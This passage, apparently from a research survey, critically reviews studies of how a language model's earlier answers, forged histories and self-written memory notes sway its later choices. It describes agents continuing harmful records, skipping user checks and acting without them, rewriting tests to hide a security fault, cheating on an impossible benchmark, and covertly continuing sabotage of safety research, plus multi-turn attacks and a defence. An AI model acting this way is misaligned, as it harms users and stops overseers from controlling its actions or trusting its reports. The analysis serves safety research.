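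The model changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was masked and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, but the published averages imply that it changed a masked one about 12% of the time because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the answer masked and 39.2% with it visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no information the model could not have worked out again.

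Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the model had simply copied the visible answer without considering the question. They had it pick the even number from a pair, which it could do perfectly, and displayed the wrong choice as its earlier answer. Averaged over the types of advice, it rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but gave up its real answer in only 8.8%, so it did process the question again. But the test can't exclude copying on the latitude questions, where the model was less sure of the right answer. In about a quarter of trials, it also kept a plainly wrong answer that it had never given.

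Alternatively, the model might favour anything in its context over what it learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities, listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, and asked about those, so that the facts were in the context as well as the earlier answer. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was masked (33.2%).

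In the most relevant test, the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size instead of to the model itself. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was masked, so the effect had disappeared. The information in the answer does not easily explain this result. If the model had treated a visible answer as evidence about the latitude, another model's answer should have counted at least as much as its own.

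The authors conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency. A simpler possible explanation is that the model predicts what one speaker will say next. People are much less likely to reverse an answer they just gave than to reverse someone else's. A model that had learned this from human text would behave the same way without giving any special weight to its own position. The experiment therefore supports an effect of authorship, but it can't show whether the model is committed to its earlier answer or is inferring what a consistent speaker would say.

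These questions are also very different from harmful requests. The model had to answer the same question twice, whereas a user who escalates asks for something new, and a speaker can grant a small favour and refuse a larger one without being inconsistent. Gemma 3 12B answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, a reasoning model, were also less likely to change their answers when those answers were visible, but the detailed analysis focuses on the 12B model.

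The same experiments also show that outside pressure can easily undo an earlier answer. When the first answer was hidden from the model, contradicting advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, given the adviser's stated accuracy, while agreeing advice changed it by about the right amount. When the first answer was visible, contradicting advice still had about twice the justified effect. If this held for requests, an earlier refusal would make a model somewhat less likely to give in when a user objects, but the objection could still outweigh the refusal.

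### A moral judgement credited to different authors

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether it matters who a rating is attributed to, using eight models and 78 moral dilemmas. They had each model rate a dilemma on a seven-point scale between two options and recorded the probability it gave each point. They then repeated the dilemma and added a rating the model had not favoured, presented as the model's own previous answer, the user's answer or another AI's answer. The model counted as adopting the added rating if it now gave that rating a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

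In a related test, the line presented the position as the model's past answer, as something to consider when answering, or as a view some people hold. The last column of the table gives the rates when the model was told to consider the position.

| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
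| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

GPT-4o behaved as the own-position account predicts. The same rating influenced it about five times as much when it was labeled the model's own as when it was labeled another AI's. Every model adopted its own position more often than another AI's. But Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 adopted the user's position exactly as often as their own, and GPT-5.4's rates for the user's position and its own differed by under three points.

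Wang and Koch group the first three models as older and the other five as newer. When the line presented the position as their own past answer, the five newer models adopted it in 12% to 42% of trials, compared with 80% to 100% for the three older ones. Wang and Koch link the difference to developers' work against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Age is a doubtful explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2, in the older group, came out about a year after Phi-4, in the newer group. The difference may have more to do with how each company trains its models.

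The five models can still be swayed in other ways. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 85% of trials when the prompt told it to consider that position, but in only 12% when the prompt said the model had chosen it before. It seems to discount claims about its own past, which would be reasonable because the claims were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its favoured rating a probability of about 98% on average, so a claim that it had answered differently was not very credible. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o was also among the more confident models and went along with the false history about nine times in ten.

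The design therefore tests both whether a model accepts that it gave an answer and whether it sticks to answers it has given. Kumaran and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by showing the model its real answer in an assistant turn. The concession in a foot-in-the-door conversation is usually real too, so the low rates for newer models do not show that their own concessions would have little influence.

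### The word "your"

Unlike a neutral statement, the line about the model's past answer opened with an instruction to take note and used the word "your". To separate the effects of these two features, Wang and Koch tested all four combinations on 20 dilemmas with four models. With the four models' results pooled, removing "your" lowered adoption significantly, and adding it to a neutral line raised adoption. Removing only the instruction made no significant difference. They conclude that the word "your" is responsible for the effect.

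The results for individual models support this conclusion less than the pooled result does. On GPT-4o, adoption was 80.6% with both elements, 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with the instruction alone and 10.8% with neither. Each element had little effect without the other. If their separate effects had added up, adoption with both would have been about 27%. On Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough. Adoption was 35.8% with "your" alone, 32.5% with the full line and 10.0% with the neutral one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly responded to either element.

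A single word that assigns authorship can change the answers of some models but not others, and GPT-4o responded strongly only when the prompt also drew attention to the claim. This matters for compliance research mainly because two experiments that supply the same history could get different results if only one introduces it as something "you" did.

### What happened after a counter-argument

Wang and Koch then tested whether the models would keep the positions they had adopted. For each trial in which a model had adopted the planted position, they presented an argument for the rating it originally favoured. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position in 26% of these trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%. The other five models fell between 27% and 42%. Wang and Koch compare this to commitment in people, since the models defended positions they had not favoured at the start.

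The counter-argument came in a separate call that repeated the dilemma and the line about the planted position, so the model had no memory of its reply from the previous round. The test measured whether the repeated line still influenced the model, and only on trials where it had already worked once. Those trials favor the dilemmas on which a model is easiest to move. The figures show how well a claimed history withstands an argument, but not that adopting a position made the model more attached to it.

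Another result supports the same conclusion. How the line presented the planted position made no significant difference to whether it survived. On GPT-4o, about 24% of adopted positions survived whether the line credited them to the model, the user or another AI. The credited author still affected the final outcome, because GPT-4o adopted far more of the positions credited to itself. Multiplying the adoption and survival rates shows that positions were both adopted and survived in about 22% of all trials when credited to the model, 11% when credited to the user and 4% when credited to another AI.

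### Small steps and group pressure

A separate experiment by Wang and Koch suggests how gradual escalation could work without any commitment. They reminded each model of its real first rating and added an argument for a different one. Six of the eight models moved 31% to 50% of the way toward a rating one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way toward a rating four or more points away. A user who always asks for slightly more than the last reply might therefore meet less resistance at each step. However, the experiment tested only single steps, so it can't show whether a model that has moved two points would then move two more, as a foot-in-the-door effect would require.

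The pattern also did not appear on 17 factual questions, where distance had a significant effect on only one of four models. Refusals of harmful requests might behave like answers to factual questions, if training has made the right answer clear, or like moral judgements, where a model weighs competing considerations.

In another experiment, the model gave a judgement and then read arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions. When all three disagreed with it, the five models that the authors call more capable lost most of their confidence in the first judgement in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. When one of the three agreed with it, the rates were 7.3% and 69.1%. The stronger models held their positions better, but the experiment did not hide the first judgement from them, so they may have been staying consistent with it or may have reached the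 same view again.

All of these results concern ratings on dilemmas with no agreed answer. A model that moves from 2 to 5 on such a scale breaks no rule, and refusal training has little influence on its choice. When a request is harmful, the influence of the earlier reply competes with a trained tendency to refuse. Even if authorship has a large effect on open questions, its effect on harmful requests could be much smaller, or could appear only near the border between requests the model grants and requests it declines.

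### Essays that GPT-4o wrote itself

The experiments on ratings use very short replies. In two preregistered studies reported in *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a whole essay that was either positive or negative about Vladimir Putin. An essay is closer to the kind of concession that a user might seek. The model's attitude to Putin afterwards moved towards the view in the essay, and it moved much more when the request gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write.

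Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) explains that the method comes from research on cognitive dissonance, a theory that predicts the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues say that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of human selfhood, but that it remains unclear how closely the mechanism resembles the one in people.

The basic shift in attitude after writing the essay is weak evidence that the model's own reply matters. An essay praising someone adds favourable claims to the context, and these might change the next answer whoever wrote them. The effect of choice is more interesting because those claims alone don't predict it. But the two requests may also have produced different essays. A model that supposedly chose to write in praise might write more enthusiastically, and the stronger text might then explain its later attitude. Using the same essay after both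 versions of the request would separate these explanations, and attributing that essay to another writer would show how much authorship matters.

In the replication with human participants by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, free choice made no significant difference, so GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account of dissonance than the people did. It may have learned the expected result from the many descriptions of the classic experiments in its training text. If so, the effect of choice would be weak evidence of how the model treats its own replies in other settings.

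### Positions that change without a concession

Other parts of the context can also shift a model's position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models where they stood on a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and asked again. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince another over ten rounds. In the remaining tasks, a model read long political texts or did its own research, and nobody tried to convince it.

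| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The figures are the share of stated positions that changed. The reading results matter most here because the model took no side while reading, so it had no new position of its own to be consistent with. Some of the changes may be noise, since even Gemma 3 12B changed about 12% of its answers when asked again with no new information. But the models' positions moved towards the politics of the text they had read, which random changes would not do.

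The larger changes in debates don't show that talking has more influence than reading, because the debates and persuasion used moral dilemmas and safety queries, while the reading and research used survey questions on politics. The debates do provide some evidence against a strong version of the own-position account. One model accepted the safety queries and the other refused them. If the models argued for the sides they had started on, GPT-5 changed its position more than half the time, even after ten rounds of arguing for it.

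Geng and colleagues also tested which part of a text causes the change. They masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and, in a separate test, gave the model only those sentences. On the conservative texts in this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions with the full text and 83% to 90% with the relevant sentences masked. Geng and colleagues infer that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone produced changes in 77% of cases, and the fifty most relevant produced 90%. For Grok 4, either part of the text alone had nearly as much effect as the full text, so the test doesn't show that framing matters more than information.

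A model's stated positions also don't reliably predict what it will do. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance, such as picking a restaurant in a way that favours or opposes veganism. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices. During persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Complying with a request is a choice of this kind, so a study that only asks a model for its opinion could miss a slow change in its behaviour.

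### Replacing earlier replies with filler

Researchers have tested how a model's own replies affect ordinary conversations by removing or replacing those replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examines what happens when they are left in. In 150 real conversations containing 729 replies by GPT-5.2, a second model judged that something in an earlier reply had made 104 of the replies (about 14%) worse. The most common problem was that the model carried over the content or manner of its earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. For example, one user asked a model to reflect on a piece of code and received another version of the code.

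The experimenters then took 96 of these cases, replaced every earlier assistant turn with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96, so length alone was not the cause. But this result was almost certain for facts and code, because a false fact can't carry over from a reply that no longer contains it. The experimenters also didn't rerun the cases with the original replies left in place. Some problems would have disappeared on a second try anyway, either because GPT-5.2 answered differently or because the judging model changed its verdict.

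The result for ignored instructions is more useful because GPT-5.2 could also have misread the user's request when the context contained filler, but it never did in 39 cases. Of these problems, ignoring instructions is the closest to a concession that affects a later request. Pattern continuation explains it well, because the model kept producing the same sort of text. The model also did this against the user's current wishes, whereas a user who escalates wants it to continue.

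In one of the filler conversations, GPT-5.2 apologised for earlier replies that it had not written, describing them as unrelated garbage. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model may treat text as its own because it appears in an assistant turn, even when the text is plainly out of character. If so, supplied history is a reasonable substitute for real history. The case also shows a practical problem with replacing a model's replies, since a model that detects something wrong with its earlier turns may become more careful for that reason.

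*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that models often gave better answers when each of their earlier replies was replaced with a one-sentence summary. The summaries kept the main information but removed most of the wording. Models tended to repeat themselves when the full replies were in the context, and their answers became about 25% shorter with the summaries. The same method would be useful for studying harmful requests. If a summarised concession raised compliance as much as the full reply, the form of the reply could not be the main cause. If the rise disappeared, the cause would be the wording or the details left out of the summary.

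These experiments do not show how much a model's own earlier replies affect its safety. They measured answer quality, and more than a third of the user messages made sense without earlier context, which is probably less common when a user escalates their requests.

### A defence that rewrites the first reply

D-Judge, a defence by Gong and colleagues, rewrites a model's replies before they reach the user. In a test with GPT-4o, rewriting only the first reply reduced the share of conversations that ended in harmful answers. This might seem to show that the first reply steers everything after it.

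The D-Judge defence works largely by inflating the harmfulness scores that guide the hostile user. In these tests, that user is a program that has another language model score each reply and uses the scores to choose its next message. D-Judge changes a reply's wording, but not its meaning, so that the scoring model rates it as more harmful. The scores then overstate the program's progress, and it continues along an unpromising line. If a harmless reply receives the highest score, the program may even stop, because it counts the conversation as a success.

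Gong and colleagues ran another test that supports this explanation. They left the scores unchanged but made the program move on from some messages that had brought no improvement. Its success rate fell as they forced more of these moves. The program evidently depends on the scores to find messages that work, so misleading scores can make it fail even if the model's earlier reply has no influence on later ones.

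Unlike the own-reply contrast, this design also doesn't hold the user turns fixed. Changing the first reply leads to different user messages, which could explain any later difference. Replaying the same user turns after both versions of the first reply would remove this problem, but it still wouldn't test the concession, because the two versions mean the same thing and the model concedes the same things in both.

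## Harmful steps in an agent's own record

In one experiment, four leading chat models received a list of three harmful steps they had supposedly taken and had to choose what to do next. With a neutral system prompt, they never chose a harmful option. With a one-sentence instruction added to stay consistent with the record, they chose one in 91% to 98% of cases. For these models, the instruction to follow the record seems to matter much more than the record itself. Some other models often chose harmful options without that instruction, and tests with more realistic records have found a small effect even in strong models.

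### Choosing the next action from a log

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment system. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds both the action and its result to a log, and the model receives the whole log before it writes the next action. If s is the system prompt, g the task, aᵢ an action and oᵢ its result, the context before action t is

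Cₜ = (s, g, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

The model computes its next action from this context the same way it computes a chat reply, but the context contains far fewer user turns. In a chat, each further harmful step usually needs a new request, which the model can refuse. An agent may take a hundred actions from one request, so if an early action was harmful, the agent has to stop without anyone asking it to reconsider.

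An agent may not have taken the harmful steps in its record. Some systems pass one log between several models, for instance one that plans, one that uses tools and one that checks the results. A user can resume an old session with a newer model, and an attacker may be able to forge part of the log. In all these cases, the ideal response is to stop and report the problem. Researchers test whether models do this by giving them a record that contains harmful steps and counting how often they continue the harmful behavior.

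### Three harmful steps and four options

For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios, ten in each of ten areas such as healthcare, finance and academic integrity. Each scenario lists three harmful steps as already taken, describes a decision, and offers two safe options and two harmful ones. The safe options are to correct the problem or pause for someone to review it, and the harmful options are to continue the harmful course or escalate it.

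In a scenario about exam cheating, the model takes the role of a student who has joined a private chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it after learning that this broke the rules, and used it to plan the final stretch of study. The material now seems to match several exam questions, and a classmate asks whether the student will keep using it. The model can notify the instructor and stop, seal the material and ask the integrity office for a ruling, quietly keep using it, or share selected answers with allies.

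Rodríguez Salgado gave every scenario to 17 models from five companies under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only told the model to choose one action from the list. The other added a sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the record.

| Model | Chose harm with the neutral prompt | Chose harm with the consistency instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
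| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The five models not shown chose harm in 13% to 41% of scenarios with the neutral prompt and in 55% to 100% with the instruction.

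Among the Claude and GPT-5 models, the instruction had the largest effect on the most capable ones and little effect on the smallest. But the small models were not reliably safe. In one scenario, the record described an effort to play down an outbreak of infections, and public health officials asked whether cases had been clustering. With the instruction, 16 of the 17 models chose a harmful answer, including Haiku 4.5, which resisted in most other scenarios.

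### The controls

Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list, so Rodríguez Salgado reran five of the models with the options in three other orders, for 300 choices per model and prompt. With the consistency instruction, the share of harmful choices was lower than in the original order by 7 points on Sonnet 4.6, about 5 on Qwen 3.6 Flash and at most 1 on the other three. The large effect of the instruction therefore does not depend on the order of the options.

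The order mattered more with the neutral prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of choosing harm fell from 76% to 47%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 48% to 42%. On Gemini, the gap between the two prompts more than doubled, from 24 points to about 53, contrary to the paper's claim that it stayed within a few points of its original value on every model. Both models still chose harm often whatever the order, and 47% is probably the better estimate for Gemini.

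Another control kept the instruction to stay consistent but replaced the three harmful steps with safe ones. The rate of harmful choices was then at most 7% for 16 of the models and 8% for GPT-4o mini. The instruction alone is therefore not enough to produce frequent harmful choices. This is to be expected, since staying consistent with safe steps means continuing to choose safe ones.

Rodríguez Salgado also tested records with one or two harmful steps, always with the instruction in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harm in 4% of scenarios with no harmful steps and in 100% with one. Sonnet 4.6 chose harm in 44% after one harmful step and in 98% after two. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5.5. According to the abstract and the conclusion, the model resists until the third harmful step, but the results section gives a rate of at most 3% after one and 76% after two, which would mean that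 it mostly stopped resisting at the second.

A mixed record makes the instruction ambiguous, because if two steps were safe and one was harmful, it is unclear which of them shows the strategy. GPT-5.5's results look as if it follows the majority of steps, while Gemini's look as if it follows the latest one. The labels of the mixed records suggest that the harmful steps always came last, so the experiment does not show how a model behaves when a harmful step is followed by an attempt to correct it.

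The dose test also repeated the condition with three harmful steps, and some results differed from the main experiment. Opus 4.7 chose harm in about 70% of scenarios instead of 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 5% instead of 22%. A 21-point gap between two runs of 100 scenarios is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the records differed slightly, or the model behind the service had changed. Individual rates in the table could therefore be quite inaccurate, but an error of 20 points would not account for the contrast between 0% and more than 90%.

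### Obedience or precedent

With the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose harm in 400 opportunities between them, which suggests that the harmful record itself had no strong effect on them. A system prompt that told them to follow the record did change their behaviour. The main result is therefore evidence of obedience to an instruction, not of the spontaneous escalation that a foot-in-the-door effect would involve.

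The harm scores support this reading. Rodríguez Salgado gave every option a score hidden from the models, with 7 for continuing the harmful course and 10 for escalating it. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harm in all 100 scenarios and averaged 7.60, so it must have escalated in exactly 20. For models that sometimes chose a safe option, the average gives only a range. Escalation made up at most about 5% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful choices and 26% of Opus 4.7's, and the upper limits for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 fall between those.

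The abstract says that models told to be consistent often escalate. In one scenario the paper describes, the record showed a graduate student discarding inconvenient survey data, and nine models chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. But the averages imply that such cases were a minority, and that the models mostly followed the instruction literally and continued at the same level of harm.

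A model that follows its instructions can still be unsafe. The added sentence did not explicitly ask for anything harmful, and a model could have taken it to apply only within the limits of acceptable behaviour. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but that they treat past actions as a demonstration of how this agent behaves. More capable models are better at following demonstrations, which would explain why the larger models were more affected. The results with the neutral prompt count against part of this explanation, because the large models had the same demonstration there and did not follow it. Larger models may instead be better at following system prompts.

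A useful comparison is missing: a system prompt that openly tells the model to choose a harmful option, with no record. If the four models refused that prompt, the record would have an important effect, because it would lead them to accept a request they would otherwise reject. If they complied, the record would only clarify which option the instructions called for.

A record of three harmful steps may be enough to lead models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro to choose another harmful option. They did so in roughly half of all scenarios without an instruction to be consistent. But the experiment didn't test a neutral prompt with a safe record, so these models might have chosen harmful options even without the harmful steps. Their low rates of harm in the all-safe control don't rule this out, because that control included the consistency instruction, which would push them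 towards safety.

### Why 0% may not mean no effect

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Rodríguez Salgado set it to 0, so the software always took the most probable token, and ran each scenario once per model and prompt. This design hides changes in probability too small to alter the top choice. If a harmful record raised the probability of a harmful option from 1% to 30%, the model would still pick the safe option every time at temperature 0, and the experiment would show no effect. At ordinary chat settings, the same model might choose the harmful option in almost a third of runs.

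The same setting can also exaggerate high rates of harmful choices, since a harmful option with a probability of 55% would be chosen every time. The jump from 0% to 98% on Sonnet 4.6 could therefore reflect a smaller shift in the underlying probabilities, though the harmful options must have become more likely than the safe ones in nearly every scenario.

The scenarios also differ from real agents' logs. Rodríguez Salgado wrote all the histories and harm scores, and put each history in the user's message as a few lines of narrative. A real agent's log records its actions in assistant turns, with tool results between them. A model that receives a story about a cheating student may treat the task as playing that student. It only has to name an option, not carry it out, so a harmful choice might be little more than a prediction of what the character does next. The models also ran with reasoning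 switched off where the provider allowed it. With reasoning on, a model might notice the conflict between the instruction and its safety training, or find an excuse for ignoring it.

### Permission carried over from a harmless chore

Many agents now keep notes that the software loads into later sessions. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote themselves much the same kind of consistency instruction that the experimenter supplied in *History Anchors*.

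Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each agent first took on one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked the user to confirm, the user told it, in one of six wordings, to go ahead without asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user. Each model completed 120 of these sessions.

In a fresh session, the agent then faced one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. On a ten-point scale of stakes, a model judge gave the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In 200 of the tasks, an agent that looked into the matter would find a reason to check with the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would expose the problem. Acting without the necessary check counted as unsafe. Every agent's system prompt included an instruction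 to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

In one example, the chore was to delete some test results, and Sonnet 4.6 noted afterwards that the user did not want to confirm actions. The later task was to apply settings that would have sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all ten trials without the note, but applied the settings without comment in all ten trials with it.

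The table shows the share of unsafe actions on the 200 tasks that called for checking with the user, averaged over coding and everyday life. In the transcript condition, the agent received the full text of the earlier session instead of its note.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
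| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions with notes, though its rate without them was already higher. The chores all involved coding, but the notes raised the rate of unsafe actions about as much in areas such as housing, education and personal finance. The notes also made agents skip checks that would not have bothered the user. On those tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the check in roughly 35% to 70% of trials, compared with under 1% without memory.

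Part of the problem arises when the agent writes the note. Liang and colleagues found that Claude models turned the user's remark into a standing rule in 69% to 94% of their notes, depending on the model, and a model judge rated 93% of the notes it examined as broader than what the user had said. Some of the remarks were open to this reading, since a user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may well be talking about future requests too. But permission to delete a scratch file can hardly be read as permission to move a company's money.

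Careful wording would not solve the problem by itself. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes stated a standing rule, yet its notes still carried over to most of the later tasks. The transcripts contained the user's exact words, so they did not broaden anything, but they still raised the rate of unsafe actions for every model.

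This resembles a foot-in-the-door effect only in its sequence, because in the first session the agent doesn't agree to anything it would normally refuse. It asks a sensible question, and the user tells it that it doesn't need to ask. The agent later applies that instruction too widely, which is closer to the consistency sentence in *History Anchors* than to Freedman and Fraser's yard signs.

### A correct repair repeated where it does harm

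In the permission experiment, the record contains both the agent's actions and the user's instructions, so either could explain the later behaviour. Liang and colleagues ran another experiment in which nobody gave the agent such permission. The agent worked on a small program with a failing test. The program was correct and locked against changes, but the test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, the agent received a case where the test was correct and the locked program was faulty. In one example, a permission check gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the fault.

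| Model | Hid the fault, no memory | Hid the fault, transcript of ten repairs | Hid the fault, own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

An agent counted as hiding the fault if its final version of the test no longer detected it. Most agents that hid the fault did so by changing the test to expect the faulty result. Changing the expected result had been the correct repair ten times before.

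The transcript column comes closest in either paper to a pure test of past actions. The agent saw ten examples of its own earlier conduct, with no rule attached, and the rate did not rise at all on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8. A note about the same sessions, often written as a procedure to follow, raised it by 36 to 79 points. This matches the results of *History Anchors* on the strongest models, where a record had no visible effect without an instruction to keep to it. If the models were only continuing a pattern, the transcripts should have had a larger effect, because they contained the whole pattern.

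Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, since the transcript raised its rate from 11% to about 45%. Fable 5's result is weak evidence, because its safety system ended 91% of the transcript sessions with a refusal, and Liang and colleagues counted those as not hiding the fault. Each transcript also appeared as one quoted block in a user message. An agent midway through a long session has its earlier actions in its own assistant turns, where they might have a stronger effect.

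Harm did not always increase with more sessions. After 1, 5, 10 and 15 repairs, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to hide the fault in 52%, 79%, 78% and 99% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 7%, 8%, 41% and 18%. Each rate comes from only six notes that the model wrote, tested on 50 faults, so one unluckily worded note can shift it considerably.

Liang and colleagues also tested the agents with notes on ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, Opus 4.7's by 19 points, Sonnet 5's by 16 and Sonnet 4.6's by 4. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, went from 18% to 19%. The researchers conclude that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory.

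That ranking depends partly on how runs that reached the 300-message limit without finishing are counted. The figures above count them as honest. Among finished runs only, Opus 4.7's rise shrinks from 19 points to 7, because it already cheated in 88% of them without notes, while Fable 5's rate goes from 22% to 34%. Opus 4.8's rate still rises sharply, from 60% to 95%. Comparing only finished runs is also biased, since the notes changed how often agents finished, but it suggests that the notes affected Fable 5 more than the headline figure indicates.

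*The Memory Trap* uses only scenarios in which the remembered preference does not fit, so it does not show how often notes cause harm in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues also did not vary the note's stated source. A note credited to another agent might have had less influence, as answers credited to another model did in the experiments on factual questions and moral judgements.

### Resuming a record of sabotage

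Developers have begun to test models on records that contain actual misconduct in the model's own voice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a test in which outside partners used the model as an agent doing AI safety research. The model never compromised the research when it worked from a clean start. The testers then had it continue records in which the agent had already taken small actions that undermined the work.

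An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, and a later version in 7%. The rate was 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. The models could also have revealed or repaired the earlier sabotage, which is what a user would want.

The description of this test doesn't mention an instruction to stay consistent, so the test is the best evidence in this area that a harmful record can matter without one. The result is also compatible with the zeros in *History Anchors*. The testers ran the models at temperature 1, where the software samples from the model's actual probabilities, so an option with a 4% chance will sometimes be chosen, whereas at temperature 0 it would almost never be.

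How Mythos Preview behaved when it continued the sabotage is more troubling than how often it did so. In 65% of those cases, its output did not match its private reasoning, which Anthropic takes to imply covert behaviour, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, as the card's general description of these results suggests, that version misleadingly continued sabotage in about 8% of all cases tested. The figure for the two older models is well under 1%.

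Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the test. A model would rarely encounter such a record in normal use, because some model must first have begun the sabotage. Some records contained reasoning about compromising the research as well as actions, so a model may have inferred a goal from them instead of following a precedent. When asked, the models could also tell these records from real use fairly well, with 74% accuracy for Mythos Preview and 80% for Opus 4.6, though they seldom mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted. The clean start is also not an exact baseline, which would need the same records with only the harmful steps removed.

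In a related test, Anthropic used real internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut each session just before the destructive act and had both models choose the next action. Both acted destructively less than half the time, and Mythos Preview did so less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions.

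These sessions lead up to misconduct but don't necessarily contain any, so they show how tempting a situation is, not how strongly a precedent affects the model. The rates also don't represent normal behaviour, because the researchers picked moments at which a model had already gone wrong once. Because of that selection alone, a second attempt from the same point will often turn out better.

Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which another model inserts whole harmful turns written in the tested model's voice and scores what follows. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on essentially all of the audit's safety measures and was less willing to go along with inserted text aimed at ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons. It calls the weakness on research sabotage fairly narrow. The later system card for Sonnet 5 also reports mixed results, with better resistance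 to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse resistance to inserted text and harmful system prompts. A model can evidently get better at refusing harmful requests while getting slightly easier to steer with a false record of its own actions.

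## When an earlier answer should count, and how training can limit its pull

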